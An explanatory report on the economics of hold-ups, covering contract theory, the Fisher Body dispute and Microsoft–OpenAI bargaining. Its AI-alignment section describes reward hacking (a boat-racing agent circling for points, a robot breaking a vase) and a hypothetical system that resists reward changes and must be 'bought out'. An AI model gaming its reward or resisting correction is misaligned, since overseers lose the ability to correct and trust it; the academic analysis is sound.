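# The hold-up problem in AI contracts and in bargaining between AI companies and governments

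## What the hold-up problem is, and two explanations of it

In the economics of contracts, the hold-up problem begins when one party makes a relationship-specific investment, meaning an investment whose result is worth more with one particular partner than with anyone else. Examples are a factory next door to its only customer and software written around one supplier's system. Once the money is spent, the partner can hold up the investor by demanding better terms, because the investor now has more to lose by walking away. The hold-up moves money from the investor to the partner, and an investor who expects it may also invest too little or pay for precautions that would otherwise be a waste.

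Economists developed the theory of the hold-up problem in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly to explain why some firms buy from their suppliers and others own them. Some relationships in the AI industry now look broadly similar. AI companies commit themselves to particular chips and data centres, and businesses and governments build on particular companies' models. Whether the theory fits these cases depends on its exact conditions, most of which appear in a simple example about a printing press.

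The example comes from *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978). Party A owns a press and prints for publisher B at $5,500 a day. Running the press costs A $1,500 a day. Its purchase price, spread over its life, adds $4,000 a day, so A just breaks even. The press would bring in $1,000 a day if it were moved elsewhere. A second publisher, C, would pay at most $3,500 a day for the press's services at its current location.

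An asset's quasi-rent is what it earns, once in place, above the minimum needed to keep it in its present use. Here that is $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000, or $3,000 a day. B can take only $5,500 − $3,500, or $2,000, because A would switch to C if B offered less than $3,500. This $2,000 is the appropriable quasi-rent. If C did not exist, B could take the whole $3,000.

Suppose B now says that the newspaper business is depressed and that it will pay only $4,000. A would fall $1,500 a day short of covering the cost of the press but would still do better to accept than to go to C. A would have refused the same offer before buying the press.

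Hold-up does not require a monopoly in the ordinary sense. Dozens of press owners and publishers may have been competing when A signed. Klein and colleagues distinguished monopoly rent from quasi-rent with the example of an asset that its owner can move at no cost, in a market closed to newcomers. Such an asset earns a monopoly rent but no quasi-rent.

### Opportunism after the investment

Klein and colleagues attributed the danger to opportunism, by which they meant one party failing to fulfil the contract when the other had not anticipated it. Either party can do this. A press owner who knows that the newspaper has no other printer available might report breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500, and the publisher would struggle to prove otherwise. Even a clear contract gives limited protection, because a threat to pull out the press hurts a newspaper long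 before a court can act. Their real-world example was Westinghouse, which had cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later the lawsuits were still running, and the customers who had settled had accepted substantially less than the contracts entitled them to. Klein and colleagues acknowledged a rival interpretation by the economist Paul Joskow, in which the parties had anticipated the risk of cancellation, so the episode would not count as opportunism under their definition.

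The costs they had in mind come mostly from self-protection. The publisher may keep standby facilities it would not otherwise want. Firms hold larger inventories and avoid equipment that would tie them to one partner, even when it is the better choice. Klein and colleagues noted that Victor Goldberg had already written about a "hold up" problem in government regulation, and they thought the relevance to private investors in politically unstable countries was "painfully obvious".

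If the publisher owns the press, there is no rent left to renegotiate. That is the 1978 case for vertical integration, in which one owner controls successive stages of production. The alternatives are a long-term contract, which is expensive to write and enforce, or reliance on each side's wish for future business. The argument depends on an assumption that Klein and colleagues called crucial, that as appropriable quasi-rents grow, the costs of contracting rise faster than the costs of running a larger firm. They found some support in publishing. Newspapers cannot wait a day for another printer, and they generally own their presses. Book publishers generally don't, because they can plan ahead and use a press anywhere in the United States. Magazines fall between the two, using outside printers on long contracts. The pattern is suggestive, but the theory's own proponents picked the cases.

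Oliver Williamson built a research programme on the same foundation. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he distinguished six forms of asset specificity. Physical specificity comes from an asset's design, as with a die that stamps the body panels of one car model. Site specificity comes from location, and human specificity from skills that are most useful with one partner. Dedicated assets are capacity that a supplier adds for one customer's orders. The other two are brand-name capital and temporal specificity, where value depends on timing, as with a daily newspaper that is hard to sell a day late. Some of this dependence is visible when the contract is signed, but some grows later, as when staff learn how a partner works.

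In each case, many bidders may compete for the contract at the outset, but once the winner has invested, buyer and seller deal with each other more or less alone, both during the contract and at renewal. Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation". Oliver Hart, a fellow laureate, explained it to UBS using the example of a coal mine. Any of the country's power companies could build a plant beside the mine, so the mine's owner starts out in a competitive market. After one of them has built there, the bargaining is between the owner and that company.

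Williamson also explained when the risk of hold-up leads to actual trouble. People have limited foresight, so every complex contract is incomplete, meaning that it does not specify, in terms a court can enforce, what happens in every circumstance. Most gaps do no harm because the parties adjust. Trouble arises when a large, unexpected disturbance raises the stakes between parties who depend on each other, and they stop cooperating and start acting strategically. By his count, researchers had run more than 800 tests of transaction cost economics by 2006, with broadly favourable results. These tests are strong evidence that specific assets and integration are correlated, but weaker evidence about why.

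Williamson and Klein, two founders of the theory, disagreed about whether a hold-up requires bad faith. Williamson had defined opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile". Klein, in *Asset specificity and holdups*, a later summary of the field, called that misleading. In Klein's view, a hold-up can occur without anyone lying. It is enough that the market changes in a way the contract does not cover, and that one party's concern for its reputation is too weak to stop it from taking advantage. Klein's version is more useful for commercial disputes, where motives are harder to establish than the terms of a contract.

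### Ownership and the incentive to invest

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart accepted much of this account but thought it was incomplete. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), they asked why opportunism should stop when a buyer takes over its supplier, since the supplier's former owner becomes a manager who is just as self-interested as before. They also asked why a merger should ever do harm, since the buyer could keep the old price as an internal transfer price, pay the manager the subsidiary's whole profit, and intervene only where that helped. Williamson's answer was that no owner can credibly promise such restraint, because the owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself. Grossman and Hart started instead by asking what an owner owns.

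Their answer was residual control rights, the right to decide how an asset is used where the contract is silent. Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book. If the book sells well and the publisher wants a second print run that the contract does not mention, whoever owns the press decides whether to use it for that run. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed the idea to the power to exclude others from the asset. These rights are scarce because two parties cannot both have the final say over one machine. Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, wrote that they are like any other good in that some allocation of them is best for the purpose.

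The model has three steps. First, the parties agree who will own what. Then each invests in ways that no contract can specify, such as effort or skill. Finally, once the uncertainty is resolved, they bargain over the trade. Grossman and Hart assumed that this bargaining costs nothing and that both sides have the same information, so the parties always reach an efficient deal. Their earlier investments can still be inefficient, because each party chooses its investment knowing that it will have to share the return.

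John Moore, Hart's co-author, gave a compact version in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*. Each party receives its outside option (what it would get if the negotiation failed) plus half of the amount by which the deal's value exceeds the two outside options combined, minus the cost of its own investment. In an invented example, a buyer invests an amount i, which makes trade with the seller worth 12√i, and the seller has no outside option.

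| Situation | What the buyer maximises | Investment | Value of trade | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer keeps the whole gain | 12√i − i | 36 | 72 | 36 |
| Equal split, no outside option | 6√i − i | 9 | 36 | 27 |
| Equal split, outside option of 6√i | 9√i − i | 20.25 | 54 | 33.75 |

An extra unit of investment adds 6/√i to the value of trade, which is more than it costs until i reaches 36. The buyer's investment is already sunk when the parties bargain, so its cost does not affect how they divide the value of trade. Under an equal split, the buyer pays the full cost of each extra unit but receives half the benefit, 3/√i, so it stops investing at 9. If it invested 36, it would get back half of 72 and make no profit. By investing 9, it gets back 18 and makes a profit of 9. The parties lose a quarter of the surplus they could have had, even though they bargain without friction and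 always trade.

Agreeing on a firm price in advance would solve this problem. The buyer would keep every further gain from its investment, so it would raise that investment to 36. The hold-up therefore depends on the gap in the contract as much as on the sunk cost.

Ownership is a partial remedy. Suppose that owning the asset lets the buyer earn 6√i without this seller. The buyer's payoff is then 6√i plus half of the remaining 6√i, or 9√i in all, so it invests 20.25. The buyer never uses this outside option, but having it improves the buyer's bargaining position enough to raise the surplus from 27 to 33.75.

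But the seller now lacks the asset, and if the seller also has an investment to make, it will invest less. Suppose the seller can invest j, which adds 4√j to the value of trade and gives the seller an outside option of 2√j if it owns the asset. With the asset, the seller invests 2.25 and adds a net 3.75. Without it, the seller invests 1 and adds a net 3. Moving the asset from seller to buyer therefore raises the net value of the buyer's investment by 6.75 and lowers that of the seller's by 0.75, so the buyer should own it. If the seller's investment were the more productive of the two, the seller should own it instead. The benefit and the drawback of integration both come from the way ownership changes incentives to invest, so the model can explain separate firms as well as mergers.

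A third party who owns an asset but contributes little can also stop a worthwhile investment, because the investor has one more person to pay. Hart and Moore showed this with the example of a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one customer, a tycoon, and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. The chef expects a third of the 240, or 80, which is less than the cost of learning the cuisine, and so does not learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine.

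One weakness of the model, which David de Meza and Ben Lockwood raised in 1998 and Moore openly acknowledged, is that its predictions can change radically under a different bargaining rule. In some bargaining games, an outside option matters only if leaving would pay better than an equal share of the whole deal. In the example above, a buyer who owns the asset would get 6√i either way, so the asset adds nothing and investment falls back to 9. An alternative partner may therefore be worth little in a negotiation unless the threat to switch is believable.

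The two explanations place the damage at different times. Williamson drew this contrast himself, grouping his own theory with those concerned with governing the relationship after the contract, and the property-rights theory with those concerned with incentives beforehand. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since Klein and colleagues also expected firms to avoid specific investments. But it affects what evidence is available. Haggling, delay and litigation leave records, whereas under Grossman and Hart's assumptions the negotiation would look amicable and the only sign of trouble would be an investment that nobody made. Moore came to think that the model puts too much weight on such investments, and that inefficiency after the fact is "even more important" in the real world.

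### Why contracts have gaps at all

Both explanations assume that contracts are incomplete rather than deriving this from more basic premises. Williamson attributed the incompleteness to limited foresight, and Grossman and Hart attributed it to the cost of describing every contingency. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) found a tension in these models between the parties' inability to describe the goods they will later trade and their ability to work out what each investment is likely to earn them. They argued that such parties can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

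Maskin and Tirole used a system of fines to get the parties to tell the truth when the time comes. In one version, the first party makes a report. If the second party challenges it, the first pays the second a fine, and if the challenge fails, the second pays twice as much to an outsider. With suitable rules, neither side gains by lying. So under fairly general conditions, parties who can't describe the future can achieve as much as if they could, provided they can commit not to renegotiate. In the worked example, the buyer could in principle get back to 36 with no change of ownership.

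The fines lose their force if the two parties expect to renegotiate, because they would rather tear up the contract and share the money than hand it to an outsider. Hart and Moore (1999) based their reply on this in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*. In their model, a buyer and a seller could trade any of a large number of widgets, only one of which will turn out to be the right one, and the seller can invest beforehand to make a low production cost more likely. The two reach the best outcome if they can commit not to renegotiate, but otherwise having no contract is approximately the best they can do, even when they can describe the widgets in advance. Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, similarly showed that as the number of possible trades grows, the outcome of any long-term contract of this type approaches the one that the incomplete-contract models had assumed.

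Maskin and Tirole also had an answer to that. These models assume that the parties are indifferent to risk. If the parties dislike risk even slightly, the contract can set a fine of random size, which hurts the payer more than it benefits the recipient. The money can then stay between the two of them without the temptation to renegotiate ruining the scheme. Hart suggested that a party might insure itself against the random fine, and Maskin and Tirole replied that the parties could keep the randomising device secret from insurers. They said openly that nobody should expect to see such mechanisms in use, and that they were challenging the logic of the models.

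The critics seem to have been right about the logic, at least in Hart's view. The economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored*, praised Hart for having the courage "to admit defeat" over the foundations. Hart then looked for other reasons why contracts have gaps. One, summarised in Organizations and Markets' *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (2013), is that parties leave gaps on purpose because explicit clauses can make later renegotiation harder. Maskin also conceded, in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, that an indescribable future can matter where the theorem's conditions fail. In 2014, Moore wrote that the profession still had no watertight theory of incompleteness.

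The objection has limited practical importance because it concerns why rational parties would leave a gap in a contract and doesn't affect the account of what happens once there is one. Maskin and Tirole themselves started from the observation that most real contracts are vague or silent on significant matters. In a particular dispute, one can read the contract to see whether it has a gap.

### Four tests for a hold-up

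The theory gives four things to look for in a real case.

1. A sunk, relationship-specific investment. One party has spent money or effort that it cannot recover, and the result is worth clearly less with the next-best partner. Size alone proves nothing: a large investment that many others would gladly use creates little appropriable quasi-rent.
2. A gap in the contract. The terms are silent or vague on the point in dispute, have run out, or cost so much to enforce that the injured party cannot wait for a court. Where a firm and enforceable price covers the matter, the partner has little to exploit.
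3. A later demand that exploits the dependence. The partner asks for better terms than it could have obtained before the investment. A useful check is what it offers to newcomers who have sunk nothing. If they face the same price rise, the likelier causes are scarcity, higher costs or ordinary market power.
4. A loss of efficiency. This can take the form of lower investment, standby capacity, delay or litigation. If money changes hands and nobody behaves differently before or after, the case is one of redistribution.

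A party that fears a demand may hold back its investment, which causes a real loss even if the other party never makes the demand. Such a loss is evidence of a hold-up problem, but it doesn't show that anyone has carried out a hold-up.

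## What fills the gaps in contracts: the Fisher Body dispute and the analogy with AI alignment

A vague contract can let one party hold up the other, yet many firms deal with each other under vague contracts for decades without trouble. Ronald Coase, whose 1937 essay *The Nature of the Firm* founded the economic study of why firms exist, thought this was normal. As a student touring American factories in 1932, he had worried that a supplier might buy specialised machinery for a single customer, who would then press for a lower price. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, recalled that the businessmen he consulted were unimpressed by this worry. The customer could, for example, buy the machinery itself and leave it in the supplier's plant.

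Coase also visited A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames, mainly for General Motors (GM). Much of its equipment suited only GM's cars, and it shipped the heavy frames hundreds of miles to Michigan. The two companies stayed on good terms for decades. He concluded that a long-term contract usually handles specialised assets better than a merger does, and that firms usually avoid opportunism because it would lose them future business.

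Klein and colleagues also thought that reputation does much to keep firms from exploiting gaps in contracts. In their 1978 account, a firm keeps its word as long as the present value of the business it would lose exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. A customer can discourage cheating by paying a little more than it needs to, which gives the supplier something to lose. A relationship-specific investment can have the same effect. The ice-cream chain Tastee-Freez made its franchisees buy all their equipment except a patented feeder, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. The equipment was worth little without the feeder, so a franchisee who let quality slip and lost the franchise would also lose much of the investment. This also left franchisees exposed to cheating by the chain, and their main protection was that it wanted to sell more franchises.

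Reputation is less effective at preventing cheating when both sides know which deal will be their last. Neither has future business to protect in that deal, and expecting cheating in it can undermine the earlier deals too. Klein and colleagues thought a valuable brand name helps, because a firm that cheats lowers the price it could get for the name.

### The Fisher Body dispute

How often reputation fails is an empirical question that economists have debated mostly through the case of GM and Fisher Body. In 1919 GM agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. Most cars at the time had open, largely wooden bodies. Closed bodies needed metal panels, and the dies that stamped the panels for one model had little value for any other. The exclusive contract protected Fisher by preventing GM from threatening to switch suppliers after Fisher had bought the equipment.

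It also gave Fisher a near-monopoly over GM's supply for ten years. The contract therefore set the price at Fisher's cost, excluding interest on capital, plus 17.6%. Fisher could not charge GM more than it charged other carmakers for similar bodies, and arbitrators would settle price disputes.

In the 1978 account, these terms broke down when demand rose sharply and shifted to closed bodies. Fisher now made many more bodies per dollar of capital, so GM thought the fixed margin too generous. Fisher also refused to build its plants next to GM's assembly plants. GM found the arrangement "intolerable" by 1924 and completed a merger in 1926. Klein's later versions added that Fisher could profit from using too much labour and keeping its plants far away, because an extra $100 spent on wages or transport brought it $117.60 from GM, while GM paid no such margin on the cost of capital.

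Coase found in the records that GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919 and bought only the remaining 40% in 1926. Klein and colleagues had mentioned the earlier stake in a footnote, adding that the six Fisher brothers kept control of the company. They had a point about control, because a voting trust held GM's shares until October 1924, and its four trustees, two from each side, could act only unanimously.

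The evidence for the claim about the plants was weaker. The body plants that Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 stood near GM plants in Flint, St. Louis, Buffalo and elsewhere. GM paid for some of them, and in 1922 Fred Fisher, the eldest brother, suggested building on land owned by GM's Chevrolet division. Coase also found no evidence of deliberately wasteful methods. Waste would have hurt Fisher's sales to other carmakers, and the brothers were rising to senior posts at GM. Fred joined its executive committee in 1922, and Lawrence Fisher took over its Cadillac division in 1925.

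Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, attributed the merger mainly to GM's wish to keep the Fisher brothers. Their employment contracts expired on the same day as the voting trust. A last-minute deal replaced their share of Fisher's profits with a stake in GM's bonus scheme, so they had little to gain from overcharging GM. From then on, GM could also vote its 60% stake in Fisher. By 1925, GM wanted to design bodies and chassis together, pay for a large expansion and stop Fisher from supplying rivals such as Chrysler. It eventually paid $136 million in its own shares for Fisher shares with a market value of $92.3 million.

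Freeland did find a hold-up, but he placed it after the merger. GM could buy Fisher's factories but not the brothers' skills, and as employees the brothers could threaten to leave together. Brooks noted in *The holdup game* that in 1934 William du Pont called this threat "almost a hold up". If Freeland is right, the best-known example of a merger curing a hold-up did more to make a hold-up possible than to cure one.

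A third paper from 2000, Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber's *The Fable of Fisher Body*, similarly described the relationship before the merger as one of "trust rather than opportunism". It explained the merger as a way to better coordinate production and inventories, according to Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006).

### Klein's replies and the self-enforcing range

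Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, accepted that the contract had worked well until 1924. By his count, Fisher built or bought 14 plants in those years, 12 of them near GM's. He dated the hold-up to 1925 and 1926 instead, when GM's vehicle output rose by 42% and then 48%, and Fisher's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled. GM wanted Fisher to build a large plant in Flint, beside its Buick factory. Fisher preferred to keep shipping bodies 57 miles from Detroit, where it also served Chrysler. GM had to pay the extra transport and labour costs plus the 17.6%. In Klein's view, Fisher was using the exclusive contract to extract a large payment before it would adapt, and GM made that payment through the price of the last 40%. He relied heavily on Alfred Sloan, GM's president at the time, who testified that buying the 40% was "a must". But Sloan was speaking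 in an antitrust case almost thirty years later.

Klein explains the timing with an idea from his 1996 article *Why Hold-Ups Occur*. A relationship is within its self-enforcing range as long as each side would lose more from damage to the relationship and its own reputation than it could gain from a hold-up. Suppose honest dealing is worth $12 million a year to a supplier. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $120 million if it continues indefinitely. The supplier would lose money overall on a hold-up that brought in $80 million, so it respects the spirit of the contract even where the wording is poor. If a surge in demand raises the possible gain to $200 million but the value of future dealings to only $150 million, the hold-up becomes profitable.

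Written terms ordinarily support the relationship by making some kinds of cheating illegal. After a large shock, however, they can make matters worse, because one party can ask a court to enforce terms that no longer suit the circumstances, as Klein thought Fisher could do with the exclusive cost-plus contract. This qualifies the advice to fill the gaps in a contract with firm rules, since a firm rule protects the investor only while it still roughly fits the circumstances.

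The Flint dispute looks more like a hold-up than the story of 1978 does, but it is still a doubtful example. The contract didn't specify where Fisher should build or who should pay, so it certainly had a gap, and Fisher's refusal imposed costs on GM. It is less clear whether Fisher exploited GM's dependence. A new supplier would also have hesitated to build a huge plant for one customer with only four years of guaranteed orders, and would probably have asked for a longer contract or for GM's money. Coase, whom Brooks quoted, called it "a normal business dispute". But GM would not have depended on a new supplier during the negotiations, as it did on Fisher. GM's 60% stake in Fisher gave it only partial protection, because the minority shareholders would have resisted a move that served GM at their expense.

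In 2007 Klein changed his account again. According to Brooks, who had been Coase's research assistant on the case and was not a neutral judge, Klein now agreed that Fisher had not put any plants in the wrong place. He described a hold-up in 1922, when GM asked for small body plants beside each Chevrolet factory, a request nobody had foreseen in 1919. This version is compatible with the plants Coase found, since GM financed several of them, but it is hard to reconcile with Klein's statement in 2000 that the contract had worked well until 1924. Brooks added that Fisher risked losing other customers by moving production out of Detroit and Cleveland, and that the contract let GM use other suppliers if Fisher lacked the facilities to meet GM's needs.

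*Fisher Body revisited* (Roider, 2006) presents a formal model that supports Klein's view that the rise in demand was pivotal. The model makes Klein's account more coherent, but it cannot establish what Fisher intended. The case now better supports a weaker claim, that a big change in demand can strain a contract both sides had been content with.

### Evidence from coal contracts

Paul Joskow's 1987 study *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* examined 277 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities, so it does not depend on the reading of a single case. Joskow could not directly observe how specific the investments were to each relationship, so he used three proxies. The first was whether the power station stood at the mouth of the mine. The second was the region the coal came from, because western coal varied more and left utilities with fewer alternative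 suppliers and routes. The third was the annual tonnage, since a supplier that opens capacity for one very large order may struggle to sell the output elsewhere.

All three were associated with longer contracts. Contracts for power stations at the mine lasted more than a decade longer than otherwise similar ones. We would expect this if utilities and mines foresee the danger of repeated bargaining and commit themselves in advance.

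The finding supports Klein's claim that specific investments shape how firms organise their dealings. But these firms protected themselves by contract, as Coase said they usually would, and remained separate companies. Because the study measures the length of contracts, which is a precaution against hold-ups, it cannot show how often hold-ups happen or whether the long contracts prevented them.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

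Contract theory is also useful in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In reinforcement learning, designers train a system with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does in each situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race, but the system learned to circle among the targets collecting points and never finished the course. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function to a contract in which the designer is the principal, the system is the agent, and the score is the agent's pay. A complete contract would attach the right pay to every action in every circumstance.

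They argued that designers leave gaps in a system's rewards for much the same reasons that people leave them in contracts. Designers cannot think of everything, and adding detail takes time. They leave out some goals because nobody knows how to turn them into a reward that a system can learn from, just as contracts omit terms that no court could verify. They may also leave a gap deliberately, planning to revise the rewards once they know more, much as two firms may leave a term for later negotiation. The paper therefore treats misspecified rewards as routine, and the practical task as designing well despite them.

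Several results from economics carry over to AI alignment, including one about agents with more than one task. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get less of the teaching that tests cannot measure, so a flat salary can work better. Similarly, strongly rewarding a self-driving car for speed may make it less courteous to other drivers, because courtesy is harder to measure than speed. The designer may do better to weaken the reward for speed.

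Under property-rights theory, ownership should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most. In some cases the best arrangement is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences. As a counterpart for AI, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest rewarding a system for wider results as well as for its narrow task. For example, the score of a system that labels photographs on a social network might also depend on the network's size or press coverage. This would add information that the narrow reward omits, but both are imperfect measures of what people value.

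The term "hold-up" appears only once, in a passage on renegotiation. A designer who fixes the rewards early has poor information and may later want to change them. An advanced system that could resist the change might have to be "bought out", as an employee might demand payment for giving up a favourable contract. The original rewards would set the terms of that bargain, and the system might act beforehand to improve its position. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called their ideas about such systems speculative. They suggested designing the system to be uncertain about its true reward, so that it would treat human corrections as useful information.

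### Learning the unwritten terms

Their main proposal covers cases where neither side has written anything down. Suppose a robot earns one point for each box it carries across a room. After the robot is trained, someone puts a vase in its path. If the robot would lose half a point in time by walking round the vase and nothing by breaking it, it will go straight through it.

A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker knows that the employer could deduct the damage from their wages, that other employers might hear of it, and that people would disapprove. Courts and customs supply terms that the parties left out. Since both sides know this, they can safely sign short contracts.

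Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that AI systems learn to do the same, by predicting which actions a community would condemn and counting that condemnation as a cost. In the numerical example, a predicted penalty of five points would make the robot go around the vase. They thought that giving the system a fixed list of norms was as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right action depends on the setting. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, most people would accept a broken vase, unless perhaps the vase is sacred to the patients. They also thought that learning one user's preferences would not be enough, because norms belong to groups and arise from how their members respond to one another.

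The proposal was a conjecture and a research agenda, with no experiments to support it. Part of it now looks easier than it did in 2018. Language models trained on large amounts of human writing can usually predict that people would object to the broken vase, but this doesn't ensure that they will act on the prediction when it conflicts with a reward. Stańczak, Meade, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, extended the comparison with incomplete contracts to language models and looked to social, economic and contractual arrangements for ways to deal with objectives that nobody can fully specify.

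### Where the analogy is weak

The hold-up problem begins with an investment. An AI system does not spend money or effort of its own in the usual sense, so the underinvestment that Grossman and Hart described has no direct counterpart. The closest parallel in the 2018 paper is a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which an agent gathers less information if it expects an informed principal to overrule it. An AI system could conceivably learn to do this from its rewards. This would distort its effort, but there would be no sunk investment for anyone to exploit.

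The developer does have a sunk investment, the cost of training. The buyout idea could be extended to a system that puts this investment at risk by resisting correction, although Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did not make this argument. The extension would apply only if the system could block changes to its rewards, and the developer of an ordinary system can make those changes without asking. If a system could block them, the developer would hold residual control rights without the power to use them. Aghion and Tirole drew the same distinction between formal and real authority.

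Sanctions are the other difficulty. Fines, dismissal and a bad reputation deter people because people care about money, work and standing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conceded that such penalties "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". They answered that people also punish themselves. Children learn early to feel shame or guilt at breaking a rule, even when nobody punishes them, and designers could build something similar into AI systems by making predicted disapproval count as a loss.

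This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that a machine has nothing to fear, but it brings back part of the original problem. The developer must still decide whose disapproval counts and how much, and a system may find actions that its predictor wrongly approves. Klein's arithmetic also applies, so a penalty of five points protects the vase only if the robot would gain less than five by breaking it. Most people would want the robot to break the vase in the medical equipment case, but a badly specified reward could lead it to do the same when nothing important is at stake. A human worker who gave in to a similar temptation would also face sanctions from an employer, a court and neighbours, all of which exist independently of the worker. A penalty inside the reward function has no such independent support unless people outside the system can detect the violation and correct it.

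## Whether AI companies and their compute suppliers can hold each other up

Unlike AI systems, AI companies have investments of their own to lose. A developer writes its software around the chips and data centres that its compute provider supplies, and the provider builds data centres to fill the developer's orders. The journalists, lawyers and regulators who have studied these partnerships write about dependence, leverage and lock-in but don't use the term "hold-up", so this report goes further than they did by applying the theory here.

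The best-documented case is the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, because a lawsuit made many internal emails and depositions public. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, went through more than 200 documents. Musk's side chose the latest batch to support his claims, so the record is partial.

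### How each company came to depend on the other

At first OpenAI changed suppliers easily, which made it hard for them to hold it up. In 2016 it ran its research on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. When that contract came up for renewal, OpenAI moved to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. In 2017 Microsoft decided that a project to beat the best players of the video game Dota 2 would cost it too much, and OpenAI took the work to Google. Microsoft's chief technology officer complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the general-purpose chips on which most AI models run.

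Under a 2019 agreement, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion, and received the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. Microsoft also gained approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure. These decisions needed a majority vote of the limited partners, weighted by how much each had invested. Microsoft had invested 85% of the total, so it could veto them, although it had no seat on the board.

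OpenAI also had a powerful right under the terms that applied until 2025. Its board could end Microsoft's access to later models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work.

OpenAI now had to adapt its systems to Azure. Changes in its public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months after the deal, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had built exclusively for OpenAI.

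Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, worried about the company's dependence on OpenAI. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft, then a small company, for its personal computer's operating system. GeekWire reported from the trial in 2026 that Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". He said Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams and was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". As a witness for a defendant, he had reason to stress the risk, but he wrote the email well before the lawsuit.

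Microsoft's main protection was its licence. Nadella said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to carry on alone. In the property-rights theory, this is an outside option that makes investing safer. But OpenAI's board could weaken it by declaring AGI, and the rights were probably worth much less without OpenAI's staff. General Motors had faced a similar difficulty with the Fisher brothers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, also in November 2023, Microsoft prepared to hire the whole team at an estimated cost of $25 billion.

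### The renegotiation of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to remove the cap on its investors' profits and turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shareholders and a stated public purpose. A financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025, and the change needed Microsoft's consent.

OpenAI and Microsoft had to settle what share of the new company Microsoft would receive. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Microsoft's preference for the lower figure makes sense if its old claim, which had capped returns, was worth a roughly fixed sum. For example, a hypothetical $50 billion claim would be 28% of a company worth $177 billion but 14% of one worth $353 billion.

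Microsoft had the better outside option because, if the talks had failed, it would have kept its veto and existing rights, while OpenAI would have lost the SoftBank-led funding. The deadline therefore strengthened Microsoft's position. But failure would also have damaged OpenAI, in which Microsoft had a large interest, and OpenAI's board could still have declared AGI. According to Jing, who worked on the FTC inquiry, OpenAI also threatened antitrust action over cloud-spending requirements that it found too restrictive.

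The companies signed the final agreement on 28 October 2025. The main terms, most of which OpenAI (2025) published that day, were these:

| Subject | New terms | Who mainly gained |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | Microsoft consents | OpenAI |
| Ownership | Microsoft holds about 27%, worth some $135 billion, with no cap on its returns | Microsoft |
| Azure purchases | OpenAI commits to buy a further $250 billion | Microsoft |
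| Other clouds | Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal on new computing work | OpenAI |
| AGI | An independent panel must verify any declaration | Microsoft |
| Models and products | Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 and includes models made after AGI | Microsoft |
| Research methods | Microsoft's access ends in 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI |
| Independence | Microsoft may pursue AGI without OpenAI; OpenAI may develop some products with other companies | Both |

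The removal of the cap mattered because in January 2023 Microsoft's president had projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, with the figure rising by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI used its new freedom six days after the deal closed, when it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS.

### Amazon's investment and the amendment of 2026

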